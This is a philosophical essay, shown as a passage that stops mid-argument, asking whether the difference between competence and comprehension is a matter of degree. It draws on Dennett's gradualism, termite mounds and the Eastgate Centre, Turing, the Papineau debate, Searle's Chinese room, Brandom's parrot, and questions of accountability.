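# Is the Difference Between Competence and Comprehension a Matter of Degree?

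## The two terms and the question about them

Competence is the ability to do a task reliably, whatever produces that ability. Comprehension, or understanding, is a grasp of what one is doing and why it works. People usually have both together, but elsewhere competence often occurs without comprehension. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued that living things and machines can do very clever things without understanding them, and that understanding grows out of such abilities by degrees, with no principled line where it begins. Some philosophers deny that understanding develops by degrees. The disagreement affects whom we can hold accountable for an act, whether an adult, a child or an AI model.

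### A termite mound and an office building

Termites build mounds, some of them several metres high, that ventilate the nest and keep its temperature steady. *Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) reviews measurements showing that the temperature outside can vary by 20°C in a day while the nest varies by at most 4°C. The most widely accepted explanation is that sunlight drives the ventilation. During the day, the sun warms the air in channels near the mound's surface, and this air rises and draws cooler air out of the nest. At night, the channels become colder than the nest and the flow reverses.

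No termite has a plan of the nest. There is "no architect termite," as Dennett says in a line quoted by Tufts Now, his university's news site. Each insect follows simple local rules, responding to chemical traces and to the shape of the surface in front of it. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* describes an experiment on one such rule, with termites in small artificial arenas. The termites picked up pellets of building material wherever they happened to be, but dropped them mostly where the surface curved sharply or where one material met another. Evaporation was fast in both kinds of place. An insect can follow that rule with no idea of air, heat or a nest.

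The Eastgate Centre in Harare, Zimbabwe, does a similar job, but it had an architect. Mick Pearce modelled the 55,000-square-metre office and shopping complex, finished in 1996, on a termite mound, and he can explain how its cooling works. At night, fans push cold air through hollow floors full of concrete teeth, which removes the previous day's heat. The next day, warm air from outside passes over the same teeth and loses about 3°C before it reaches the offices. Pearce can also say when the system will fall short. Clouds stop heat from radiating to the sky, so when a cloudy night stays above 20°C and a clear day follows, the offices stay fairly warm. On some afternoons, within two or three weeks of the year, they have reached 27 or 28°C. He also knows what he would work on next, the control system and the way air and concrete exchange heat inside the floors.

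In 1992, however, Pearce thought the mounds worked as chimneys, with hot air leaving at the top and drawing cold air in at the bottom. In Engineering for Change's *Eastgate for students* (2021), he reports that the biologist Scott Turner and the engineer Rupert Soar have since proved this wrong. The building still worked. According to Nautilus' *The Termite and the Architect* (2013), this was partly because its heavy concrete stores heat much as the soil around a nest does, a resemblance Pearce had not intended. He therefore understood his building well even though he misunderstood the mound. Explanations of the mound still differ. *The Termite and the Architect* credited the wind with moving the air, whereas Karibi-Botoye and colleagues favour the sun and write that nobody yet fully understands how mounds control their climate.

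Dennett liked to compare a termite "castle" with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), he said that the two look alike but that Gaudí planned the church in advance. Eastgate is a closer comparison because the building and the mound share a function as well as a likeness.

### What the two words mean

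The definition of competence does not depend on a system's internal processes. For example, if the nest stays cool, the colony is competent at keeping it cool.

Comprehension is harder to define, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept". One common thread is seeing connections. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, says the Greeks sought the good of being able to "grasp" or "see" how the parts of the world are systematically related. That fits Pearce, who can connect cloud cover to radiation, radiation to the temperature of a concrete slab, and the slab to an uncomfortable afternoon in November. *Explicating objectual understanding* holds that grasping a theory means being able to use it. On that account, comprehension is partly an ability too. The contrast would then be between being able to do a thing and also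 being able to use the reasons why it works.

Reasons are a good place to look for the difference. Dennett's paper *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) pictures the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds beside a lobster trap. Both harvest food from water, and both are shaped as they are for similar reasons. People have thought through the reasons for the trap, and a patent application sets them out. Nobody thought through the reasons for the sieve, since the larva did not and natural selection has no mind. Dennett calls a reason that explains a design, although no one had it in mind, a "free-floating rationale". For example, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it can benefit without understanding what the pushing achieves.

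The philosopher Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, draws the distinction between minds that merely act in accordance with reasons and minds that represent them. This is a useful description, but having a reason in mind and being able to state it does not guarantee comprehension. Pearce, for example, could have explained how a termite mound worked, but his explanation would have been wrong.

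### Dennett and his phrase

Dennett was born in Boston, studied under W. V. O. Quine at Harvard and Gilbert Ryle at Oxford, and taught at Tufts University for five decades. He wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion, and much of his work is about how minds could have come from mindless matter.

Dennett had used the phrase "competence without comprehension" in print by 2009, in the paper with the lobster trap. The paper takes its title from Robert MacKenzie, a Victorian critic of Darwin, who complained in 1868 that, if Darwin was right, one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this an excellent summary of the theory and disagreed only with MacKenzie's outrage. He paired it with an idea from Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work founded computer science. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did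 scientific and engineering calculations. Many of them had degrees in mathematics, and they knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic was.

In his essay *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), written for *The Atlantic*, Dennett described competence without comprehension as something Darwin and Turing had both discovered. In *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?* (2013), a talk at an Oxford conference, he called the phrase his "bumper sticker" for their two ideas. The idea became a main theme of his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). By then he was applying it to the process of natural selection, to organisms such as termites, and to machines.

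Two accounts of the book are hard to reconcile. Clatterbuck takes Dennett to conclude that genuine comprehension is uniquely human, and quotes his rule that we should not credit a creature with comprehension if competence alone would explain what it does. But according to Tufts Now, the book says natural selection produced "a degree of comprehension" in other animals where it proved useful, for example in a chimpanzee that fishes for ants with a twig. The 2009 paper already contains elements of both views. After offering the phrase, Dennett adds that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it has no comprehension at all. Whether these claims are consistent depends on what one means by calling comprehension a matter of degree.

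### Three meanings of "a matter of degree"

Someone who calls comprehension a matter of degree may mean only that one can have more or less of it, which is hard to deny. One student can apply a formula, another can also derive it, and a third can say where it stops being true. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, describes comprehension as "partial and variable, even in our own species", and *Explicating objectual understanding* likewise treats understanding as graded, with a threshold for saying outright that someone understands.

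Calling the difference a matter of degree can also mean that the boundary of comprehension is blurred. In some borderline cases, no further fact about the creature or machine would settle which word to use. This goes beyond saying that comprehension comes in amounts, because something that comes in amounts can still have a sharp boundary. Exam marks, for example, run from 0 to 100, but the pass mark is exact. Dennett wrote in 2012 that there is "no principled line" above which true comprehension begins. Because he rules out only a principled line, people can still draw one for practical purposes, as examiners do.

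In its boldest meaning, "a matter of degree" says that whatever separates Pearce from a termite consists of more of the same ingredients in a better arrangement, with no extra ingredient that the termite wholly lacks. Dennett also believed this, because he thought that enough layers of mindless parts could make up a mind. He did not take it to mean that the difference is small. In his reply to Clatterbuck, he recommends starting from the assumption that even chimpanzee minds are "profoundly different from ours", and he wants to mark plateaus on the slope while still treating it as a slope. A difference of degree can be enormous, which partly reconciles the two impressions his book leaves.

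The bold meaning does not follow from the modest ones, though it is easy to assume that it does. Adulthood is an example. A fifteen-year-old is more grown up than a nine-year-old, and there is no single day on which either becomes an adult, except in law. But one difference between adults and small children is the ability to have children, which a six-year-old lacks entirely. That ability develops over several years of puberty, with no exact moment of arrival. So adulthood comes in degrees and has a blurred boundary, but it still involves a difference in kind.

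Baldness is different because it consists only in having fewer hairs. A man loses his hair gradually, and losing any single hair doesn't make him bald.

Baldness and growing up both have blurred boundaries, so a blurred boundary doesn't settle which of them comprehension is more like. A gradualist might answer that fertility too comes down to amounts of hormone and the slow growth of tissue, and that a new capacity is never anything more than enough small changes. That may be right, but it is a further argument about the underlying processes and needs its own support. Because a difference in kind can also have a blurred boundary, someone who believes that comprehension differs in kind from competence does not have to say exactly when a child begins to understand.

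### Accountability

A person is accountable for an act when others may properly call on them to explain it and to bear blame, a sanction or the duty to repair the harm. Suppose a concrete ledge falls from an office building and injures someone in the street.

If a ledge falls on a pedestrian, people will want the architect to explain why it was there and what was meant to hold it up. This duty to give one's reasons is called answerability, and it seems to require a good deal of comprehension, since nobody can give reasons they never had. If a termite mound fell on the pedestrian instead, no one would ask the termites to explain it, even though there are good reasons for its shape.

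Blameworthiness, or deserving blame, may require less comprehension. A builder who leaves out a bolt, knowing that the bolts hold the ledge up and that people walk below, is to blame even if he can't explain the engineering. We also blame people for carelessness when they fail to understand something they could and should have understood. Blame in those cases depends on the comprehension they could have had.

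A person is legally liable when a court can punish them or order them to pay, and this sometimes requires no comprehension of the act. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, and make employers pay for their staff's mistakes. The owner of the building may have to compensate the pedestrian even if the owner never thought about ledges. Criminal liability usually requires more, and for serious offences it generally requires intention, knowledge or at least recklessness.

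In this accident the architect answers for it, the builder takes the blame and the owner pays. One person could do all three, or they could fall to people who understood very different amounts. If comprehension is a matter of degree, each of the three may require a different minimum amount of it, and some may require none.

Dennett held that there is no principled line between those who comprehend and those who are merely competent. If he was right, can comprehension still determine who is accountable for an act?

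## Dennett's argument that comprehension is built up by degrees

Dennett never set this argument out in numbered steps. Most of it is in two short pieces, the 2009 paper with the lobster trap and the 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, and he went on refining it in replies to critics until 2020. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection understands nothing, yet it has produced designs that rival an engineer's.
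2. A machine that doesn't know what arithmetic is can do arithmetic perfectly.
3. So great competence does not require comprehension, either in a thing or in whatever made it.
4. Simple competences combine into larger ones, and each level of such a stack does a partial version of what we would call understanding in a person.
5. Every other ability of living things comes from parts that understand nothing, and there is no good reason to make comprehension an exception.
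6. Between those parts and a human mind lies a long series of intermediates, none of which stands out as the first that really understands.
7. Comprehension is therefore built up by degrees out of competence, with no principled line where it begins.

Few people who accept evolution and have used a calculator will dispute the first three steps. Those steps separate competence from comprehension, but Dennett concludes that comprehension is made of competence. If something can have any degree of competence without comprehending, he has to explain why more competence would ever produce comprehension. His explanation depends on steps 4 and 5.

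### Two strange inversions

Before Darwin, nearly everyone assumed that a well-made thing must have had a maker cleverer than itself. Dennett calls this the trickle-down theory of creation and Darwin's alternative the bubble-up theory. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. Over enough generations, this process produces eyes and wings without requiring foresight. The Victorian critic MacKenzie called Darwin's theory a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it put "Absolute Ignorance" where "Absolute Wisdom" belonged.

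Dennett has a plausible explanation for why the idea still bothers people. We send children to school, and discourage rote learning, because we expect them to get better at things by understanding them. He says this is almost always the right policy for human beings, but we are wrong to assume that anything else that does a job well must also have become good at it through understanding.

Turing did for calculation what Darwin had done for design. In his 1936 paper on computable numbers, he started with a human computer, a clerk whose next step depends on the symbols in front of her and her "state of mind" at that moment. She can take in only so many symbols at once, so she has to look again if she needs more. Turing then broke each of her steps into simpler ones until none required judgement.

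For example, it is hard to tell 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance. But the clerk can cross off one digit from each number in turn until one of them runs out. To do this, she only has to recognise a single nine and notice an empty space. She doesn't need to know how large either number is.

Adding one to a number can require very little understanding. In binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1, a person needs just two rules. They start at the right-hand end. If the digit there is 1, they change it to 0, move one place left and apply the rules again. If it is 0, or if there is no digit, they write 1 and stop. The rules turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). Neither rule mentions numbers, so someone could follow both without knowing that they were doing arithmetic.

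Turing wrote, "We may now construct a machine to do the work of this computer," where "computer" meant a human clerk. He also showed that a single machine could do the work of any other such machine if given that machine's rules as a string of symbols. Nobody can prove that these machines can compute everything a person could work out by fixed rules, because the everyday notion of a fixed rule is too loose for proof. But almost everyone in the field accepts this claim, which is known as the Church–Turing thesis.

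Dennett considers the objection that the understanding has only moved to the machine's designers, since Turing and later programmers knew what arithmetic was. He quotes the physicist Roger Penrose, who could not see how natural selection alone could evolve algorithms able to judge whether other algorithms are valid. Dennett replies that a machine can learn, and so surpass its designer. Turing had explained in 1950 that a machine with fixed rules can learn if those rules govern how other, more temporary rules change. He compared this to the United States Constitution.

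The reply is more convincing if we combine the two inversions. A computer needs a designer who understands something, but that designer descends from ancestors who, far enough back, understood nothing, so comprehension arose partway through the history that led to the computer.

### Reasons that nobody had

If natural selection designs without thinking, the living world must be full of good reasons that nobody thought of. Dennett calls these free-floating rationales, and one of his examples is the caddis larva's food sieve. In a passage quoted by Prospect, he says that there are also reasons for the shape of a termite mound, but that "the termites didn't have those reasons".

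*Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's 2017 book, considers the charge that he uses "reason" in two different senses. It concludes that he escapes the charge by separating the existence of a reason from its representation in somebody's mind. It adds that this way of talking is more a recommendation than the conclusion of an argument, which seems right. A biologist could say that the sieve has a function, and keep "reason" for people, without losing anything. Dennett's argument needs only the factual claim that an animal's behaviour can suit its purpose very well when the animal has no grasp of why.

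Behaviour does not always reveal whether an animal understands what it is doing. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, imagines a child who studies a weaverbird building its nest and then makes an identical one, using the same grasses in the same order. Films of the two would match, but their brains might be doing very different things. He suggests that the bird runs on the "Need to Know" principle of espionage, by which each agent gets only the information its task requires. Members of a commando team, by contrast, learn as much as possible about the whole mission so that they can improvise when something goes wrong.

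We can find out which principle applies by making something go wrong. Dennett's favourite case is an experiment that Wilsson published in 1974. Beavers dislike the sound of running water, which in a stream usually means a leak in the dam. When Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal instinct, found something similar in chicks. They beg for food cleverly, but they will beg from anything roughly the size and shape of their mother's beak.

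The beavers' mistake shows that their dam-building relies on a link between a sound and a response, and that they do not check whether any water is escaping. A failure of this kind doesn't show that the animal understands nothing, since a person who has worked in the same kitchen for years may also reach for a light switch that was removed last week.

Free-floating rationales also occur in human culture. *Mental Evolution* describes how the Yandruwandha people of Australia, in the mid-nineteenth century, made flour from a tough, seed-like part of a fern. Only a few of the recipe's many steps, such as mixing the flour with ash, were needed to make the food digestible, but nobody in the community knew which ones. The cooks understood the recipe's purpose but not how it worked, which is already partial comprehension.

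### "Sorta" understanding

In his 2012 essay, Dennett tries to gradually restore the understanding that Turing removed step by step from the clerk's work. He starts with a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions. The unit does not know what addition is, but whenever it is instructed to add two numbers, it does so and puts the sum in the right place. Dennett says that in this minimal sense it "sorta" understands addition.

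A few levels up, the operating system checks for transmission errors and fixes them. One common method is to add up the numbers in a message before sending it and again on arrival, and to resend the message if the totals differ. The operating system can correct errors this way because the processor can add. It "sorta" understands that it is correcting errors, though it doesn't really understand this.

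A chess program is higher still, and sorta understands that its queen is in danger. Underneath, it searches through possible moves and gives a lower score to those that end with the loss of the queen. Dennett's last example is Watson, the IBM system that sorta understood the questions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* when it beat two champions in 2011.

The word helps engineers and scientists describe each level by its structure, which is how its parts fit together, and by its job, which is whatever the level above relies on it to do. Someone writing a chess program can treat the processor as something that adds and ignore its circuits. The processor's grasp of addition is good enough for that purpose, though it falls short of what a school exam would require.

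"Sorta" is ambiguous, however. It can mean "to a small degree", as when a tourist sorta speaks French, or "like, but not actually", as when a scarecrow is sorta a man. Dennett needs the first sense. Yet at the bottom of his series he explains "sorta understands" purely in terms of reliable performance, which is just competence. The series shows how to combine competences into something impressive, but it does not by itself show that any level has a little comprehension.

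The fifth step is meant to close that gap. Our cells contain trillions of what Dennett called protein robots, which copy, proofread, cut and join other molecules without understanding any of it. Together they produce digestion, healing and sight, so Dennett asked, "why should comprehension itself be the lone exception?"

This argument extends a pattern from many cases to one more, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception. It would be decisive if comprehension were another job that a body does, like pumping blood, but its opponents deny that it is. The best known of them is the American philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room thought experiment is meant to show that following a program is not enough for understanding. Dennett called such people "mind creationists", which is good polemic but a little unfair, because someone who doubts the fifth step can accept every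 finding about proteins, whereas a creationist has to explain away fossils.

Dennett applies "sorta" to people as well as machines, and in the same essay he denies that there is a principled line in either case. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" sorta understands the sentence. She may know that doctors make people better but not that they need a qualification. Dennett said that he sorta understood E=mc². Many people can explain what the letters stand for, and perhaps what the equation has to do with nuclear power, but could not derive it.

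These examples support Dennett's case better than the chess program does, because the tourist's sense of the word clearly applies to them. The child understands a little now and will understand more next year. Some philosophers reply that belief is all or nothing, so you either believe that snow is white or you don't. But it is hard to say at what age a child fully believes that her father is a doctor.

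### No first mammal

If no line marks where comprehension begins, it can seem to follow that nothing really comprehends. Dennett answers with a deliberately bad argument about mammals, from his book *Freedom Evolves*. A blog post, *Rings and Bridges* (2006), sets it out in three steps, which come to this:

1. The mother of any mammal is itself a mammal.
2. If there have been any mammals, there have been only finitely many.
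3. A single mammal would need an endless line of mammal mothers, which contradicts step 2, so there have never been any mammals.

The conclusion is absurd, so one of the premises must be wrong. The second is true because the Earth has a finite age, so the first must fail somewhere. That seems to mean that some mammal had a mother that was not a mammal. But nobody could have identified that pair, since they would have been as alike as any other mother and daughter. Between the reptiles and the clear mammals came many of what Dennett calls "hard-to-classify intermediates". Somewhere among them the first premise stops being clearly true, but there is no generation at which it suddenly becomes false.

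An essay on Edge describes human ancestry in the same way. According to the essay, no *Australopithecus* mother ever gave birth to a *Homo* child, because every child belongs to its mother's species. That rule works well for any one family, but applied strictly over half a billion years, it would put us in the same species as our fish ancestors.

So Dennett can deny that there was a first mammal and still say that a cow is a mammal and a lizard isn't. He can also deny that there was a first moment of comprehension, in evolution or in a child's life, and still say that Mick Pearce understands the Eastgate Centre and that a termite does not understand its mound.

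Dennett's argument defends gradualism about comprehension by showing that it doesn't lead to the silly conclusion that nobody understands anything. But it gives no independent reason to think that comprehension came about gradually, as mammals did. Someone who believes it arose in a sudden leap will say that the comparison with mammals assumes what Dennett needs to prove.

### Four kinds of creature

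In 1994 Dennett tried to describe the intermediate stages as a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" with four floors, each housing a kind of creature that has a better way of trying things out than the kind below. He admitted the scheme was outrageously oversimplified. Suppose a poisonous red berry grows where all four kinds of creature live.

A Darwinian creature's behaviour is fixed at birth. Individuals born with a taste for the berry die, while those born avoiding it have offspring. After many generations the whole population avoids the berry, though no individual has learned anything.

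Skinnerian creatures can learn by trying different actions and repeating those that have good results. Dennett named them after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how reward and punishment shape behaviour. To learn this way, they need built-in "reinforcers", responses that happen to favour actions that are good for them. If a Skinnerian creature eats a berry, falls ill and survives, it avoids such berries afterwards.

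A Popperian creature can reject the berry without tasting it. Its brain contains information about the outer world, and it can use this inner environment to test an action before risking it. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this kind of foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The inner environment needs only enough information to weed out the worst ideas. Dennett warns against picturing it as a replica of the world, because a perfect replica would include a little stove that burned the little finger you put on it.

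Gregorian creatures can use what others have worked out. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence that also makes its user more intelligent. Words are the most powerful tools of this kind. Someone who hears "the red berries will kill you" benefits from an experiment that another person made, perhaps centuries ago. Neither the speaker nor the hearer needs to know why the berries are poisonous, but because the warning is in words, someone can ask whether it is true.

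Clatterbuck saw a difficulty for Dennett in saying on which floor of his tower comprehension appears. If Popperian creatures already comprehend, then many animals do, and his rule against crediting animals with comprehension looks wrong. If they don't, he has to explain how adding words could produce comprehension in a creature that has none. Learning what a word means seems to require some grasp of how people, words and things are related.

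Dennett replied that comprehension is an effect of using language, not a condition for starting. Infants babble, then use words, then notice that they are using them, and slowly adjust their meanings to match other people's. Adults never quite finish this process. In *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"* (2020), Dennett added that understanding comes from explaining things and also makes us able to explain them. The apparent circularity is no worse than that of the chicken and the egg, because a little understanding allows a poor explanation, which leads to slightly better understanding.

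His 2009 paper gives a physical example of the same process. You need a straightedge to draw a straight line, and the toolmaker needed another straightedge to make that one. The series began with something crude, and toolmakers then produced straighter and straighter edges until the flaws in the best were visible only under enormous magnification.

### A slope with plateaus

Clatterbuck also complained that Dennett had not explained how evolution got from Skinnerian creatures to Popperian ones. If a creature tests actions in its head, and no little person in there judges the results, Dennett needs to explain how one action gets selected. He conceded that he had skimped on this and sketched an answer. He suggested that in the simplest Popperian creatures, feelings rank the options, with some having a bad "smell" before the animal acts on them.

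Dennett offers the Garcia effect as a real intermediate case. A rat that falls ill after eating something with a distinctive smell will avoid it after that one experience. This is faster than ordinary trial and error and looks like foresight, but an experimenter can easily trick the rat because it relies so heavily on the smell. Dennett considers the mechanism a simple substitute for a model that involves more comprehension, and thinks people have something like it too. For example, he says many thinkers shy away from a hypothesis because they dislike how it sounds, before they have found anything wrong with it.

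The sketch makes it easier to imagine a gradual path between the two floors, but it is not evidence that evolution took that path. Dennett said he was not offering "a worked out and tested theory". In *Comment on Spurrett*, a reply to another critic, David Spurrett, Dennett (2018) also accepted that his "sketchy cartoons" of the four creatures needed an account of how one kind of mind led to the next. He welcomed Spurrett's proposal that competition among the actions open to an animal could supply part of that account.

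These replies place Dennett between two more extreme views. Darwin saw "no fundamental difference" between the mental faculties of people and those of the higher animals, and thought that strengthening powers such as memory and attention was enough to get from an ape to a person. Dennett thinks this overrated both the animals and the power of simple association. The linguist Noam Chomsky has proposed that a single mutation made language possible for our ancestors, and Dennett finds such a large leap incredible. He intends his slope with plateaus to avoid both mistakes.

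Dennett proposes, as a null hypothesis, that chimpanzee minds are very unlike ours. He says researchers should assume that chimpanzees lack human-level comprehension until the evidence shows otherwise. This can sound inconsistent with his view that comprehension is built up by degrees, but he states it only as a starting assumption. The primatologist Frans de Waal had argued for the opposite one, writing that if a chimpanzee behaves as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are at work.

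Dennett's null hypothesis is only that an animal lacks "human-level" comprehension. A chimpanzee could fall far short of that and still comprehend a good deal, so the hypothesis fits the claim that there is no line. But it is a policy about where to start, not evidence that chimpanzees fail to understand something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* describes recent reports of addition and subtraction in bees and self-recognition in fish. It also notes the complaint that work on animals has to meet a higher standard of evidence than work on people. If that complaint is justified, Dennett's policy may make animals seem to understand less than they do.

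### The exchange with Papineau

David Papineau, a philosopher at King's College London, pressed that point in his 2017 review of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* for the *Times Literary Supplement*. The review led to a debate in a later issue, with two rounds of letters and an introduction by Tim Crane, the paper's philosophy editor. Papineau and Dennett were both materialists, so neither was defending an immaterial mind.

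In his introduction, which Psybertron's *A New Species of Mind-Matter Explanation* quotes, Crane wrote that both philosophers think comprehension comes in degrees and that neither dismisses it completely. They disagreed about how much comprehension there is and where it is found.

Why Evolution Is True's *A philosophical catfight in the TLS* (2017) reports that Papineau objected to Dennett's claim that people can comprehend why they run from a predator while zebras cannot. For Dennett, a zebra flees from instinct, or from a kind of learning that involves no comprehension. The blog's author, the biologist Jerry Coyne, wondered how anyone could ever find out whether that is so.

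Part of the question may be testable if we specify what the zebra is supposed to understand. It might know that lions are dangerous, that one lion is hunting while another is asleep, or that it has to keep its distance. An observer could check whether it adjusts its behaviour to each of these facts, much as Wilsson checked what the beavers were responding to. If it passed some of the tests and failed others, it would comprehend its flight in part, which would give some support to both philosophers.

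The other part concerned human culture. In *Competence without comprehension*, Papineau read Dennett as holding that very little of modern culture is deliberately directed, and that even our technology owes little to people's understanding of how certain means would achieve certain ends. Papineau countered that most social scientists think advanced culture depends on that kind of understanding. He ended the review by accusing Dennett of constantly playing down people's ability to manage their own lives knowingly.

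The ash in the fern flour fits Dennett's picture, because the recipe was better than any cook's understanding of it. Pearce's cooling system for the office block fits Papineau's, because Pearce chose the fans and the concrete teeth for what they would do. Even so, some of his success was luck, since he was wrong about how termite mounds work. A definition of "comprehension" from either philosopher couldn't settle how much of culture resembles each example, because that is a historical question.

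By the end of the exchange, Papineau thought his remaining differences with Dennett were "no more than terminological". He was puzzled why Dennett insisted that his own way of putting things was the only one. Papineau could not see how the science they both accepted justified denying that animals think.

He may have been too generous in calling the differences terminological, because whether people usually know what they are doing matters for accountability. If most of what we make and do works for reasons we never understood, others can properly ask us to explain less of it.

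### Small steps and large differences

Our own history is the best evidence that comprehension can be built up gradually. Each of us was once a single cell that understood nothing, and our distant ancestors were single cells too. Unless something extra was added along the way, comprehension came from the growth and rearrangement of parts that lack it. This evidence is stronger than the series of computer programs because we know that humans, the last stage, comprehend.

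Dennett insists that neighbouring stages in a gradual process can differ greatly in what they can do. He calls an innovation that speeds up all later design work a "crane", and one of his examples is endosymbiosis, in which one simple cell took in another and kept it alive. Each gained the results of over a billion years of the other's separate evolution. The merger needed no miracle and no new kind of matter, yet it produced cells complex enough to make plants and animals possible.

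Dennett considers language a similarly powerful crane. In 1994 he argued that our species belongs "right off the scale" of intelligence that ranks the pig above the lizard, because language lets each human brain use the work of all the others.

Turing machines are an even clearer case. One that can only add and one that can imitate every other Turing machine both consist of simple rules for reading and writing symbols, and the second needs only a few dozen. An engineer could turn the first into the second by changing one rule at a time. Yet only the second can do any calculation that a clerk could, given enough time and paper.

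## Arguments that comprehension differs in kind

Dennett thought that all comprehension comes from "uncomprehending competences compounded over time", a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel quotes in his 2017 review for The New York Review of Books. Anyone who thinks comprehension differs in kind has to identify something that no amount of compounding can supply. John Searle (1932–2025) thought that it could not supply meaning.

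### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but people assume that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Its supporters concluded that it literally understood the story.

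Searle's argument against them goes like this:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English.
2. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes.
3. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's.
4. He is doing what a computer does when it runs the same program.
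5. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, whether a man or a computer runs it.

Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, understood them less well in French and less well still in German. But he said the computer's understanding was "zero", not partial like his understanding of German. Pointing out that people understand things to different extents therefore doesn't answer Searle, because it doesn't show that the computer understands anything at all.

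The most common reply is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, notes and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" meant.

That answer assumes that Searle would share any understanding the system had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a good objection by David Cole. Suppose someone asks, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no one understands them.

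Dennett thought Searle had described the program at too simple a level. In a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, he complained that the phrase "bits of paper" made the system sound hardly bigger than the man. He suggested picturing the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff. He also pointed out that a person can enjoy a pizza although no part of the person enjoys it. Searle replied that levels were irrelevant, because neither the man nor the library could attach meanings to the symbols.

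Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that gets people to feel that something must be so. A blog post, *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, quotes his later advice to "turn the knobs" on such stories, changing one feature at a time to see whether the feeling remains. The idea that a program could understand anything seems absurd if we think of the program as rules for matching shapes. It seems more plausible if we consider that a program that could really hold a conversation would have to keep track of who had done what, what the other speaker already knew and whether the last remark was a joke.

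Dennett concluded from this only that the room fails to prove that a program could never understand. He didn't claim that the programs Searle was attacking understood anything, and he was right not to, because a more flattering description of a program is not evidence that it understands.

Searle later reduced his argument to three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and formal symbols are not enough for contents. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) rejected all three. His best point is that a program lying on a shelf can't even add two and two, whereas a running program is a physical process with physical effects. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point by parodying Searle's argument: a recipe is only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe.

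A defender of Searle can answer that a cake also needs flour and butter. Searle did think that brains have causal powers that no program provides, though he accepted that a machine without those powers could behave exactly like a person. He compared this to a steam locomotive and an electric one pulling the same train at the same speed. An engineer can explain how each locomotive pulls, but Searle could not explain the brain's power to produce meaning. Dennett found it mysterious that such an important power should make no difference to behaviour.

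Searle's Chinese room shows that someone can carry out every step of a clever process without understanding what it achieves. Dennett already believed that, since it is true of Turing's clerk. The thought experiment leaves open whether the whole system understands. Even if Searle was right about programs, his argument would show a difference in kind only between programs and brains. He thought that some animals' brains produce meaning too, so his argument gives no reason to think that a chimpanzee's comprehension differs in kind from an architect's.

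In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room argument partly because a program that could converse so well was science fiction. Chatbots have removed that objection, but Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people still deny on Searle's grounds that chatbots are intelligent. Better chatbots can't refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers would be perfect.

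### The parrot that calls things red

The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom looked for the difference in what a speaker can do with a word. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It may identify red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't know that a scarlet thing is red, that a red thing is coloured or that something red all over can't also be green all over. On this view, having the concept "red" means knowing what follows from calling a thing red, what would support it and what would rule it out. That knowledge involves other concepts, so a speaker can't have the concept "red" without having many others.

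Grabarczyk's *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?* (2019), which prompted Dennett's 2020 comment, uses Brandom's idea to fill a gap in Dennett's account. People do most things automatically, but to cooperate they have to explain themselves to others, who judge whether their reasons are good. Grabarczyk suggests that this pressure helped turn competence into comprehension. He admits that people often don't know why they did something, and may invent a reason without realising it.

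His paper also discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It can show people which moves succeed, but it can't explain why. This is awkward for the inferential account because AlphaZero is far better than the parrot at working out what follows from what, at least on a board, yet it can't give or assess reasons. Defenders of the account need to decide which of these abilities comprehension requires.

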